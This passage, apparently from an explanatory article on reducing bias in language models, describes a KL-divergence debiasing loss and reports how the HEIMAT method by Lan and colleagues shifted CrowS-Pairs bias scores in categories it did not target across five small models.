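where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula works for any number of groups. With two groups, suppose the model chooses between "nurse" and "doctor", and gives "nurse" a probability of 80% for the woman and 20% for the man. The loss is then about 0.19. If training brings the probabilities to 60% and 40%, it falls to about 0.02, and it is zero when they are equal.

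Lan and colleagues applied HEIMAT to five small models, three English and two French, and tested them on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a matching alternative. A score of 50 is ideal. The test covers seven categories besides gender and race, so the five models have 35 scores for biases that the training did not target.

Of these scores, 26 moved closer to 50 and 9 moved further away. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 to 9.7 points. The religion score improved in all five models, going from 71.4 to 43.8 in BERT. But some harmful spillovers were large. The disability score of the French model CamemBERT rose from 62.1 to 77.3, and the sexual orientation score of TinyBERT rose from 47.6 to 65.5. Some categories have only about 60 sentence pairs, so individual changes are uncertain.

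Lan and colleagues suggest that the biases are related inside the models, so reducing one can reduce another. The scores could also have improved because training weakened the models' preferences in general. A model that chose between the sentences at random would score about 50 in every category. HEIMAT barely changed results on standard language tests, which is evidence against severe damage, but those tests involved further training that could have repaired some of any damage.

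The contrast with the harmful spillover on StereoSet may be partly due to how the benchmarks score models. StereoSet's combined score penalizes a less coherent model, but CrowS-Pairs does not. The debiasing methods also differ, since HEIMAT compares many group terms while the two projection techniques each removed a single direction. The spillover tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the harms and benefits may not carry over to much larger models.
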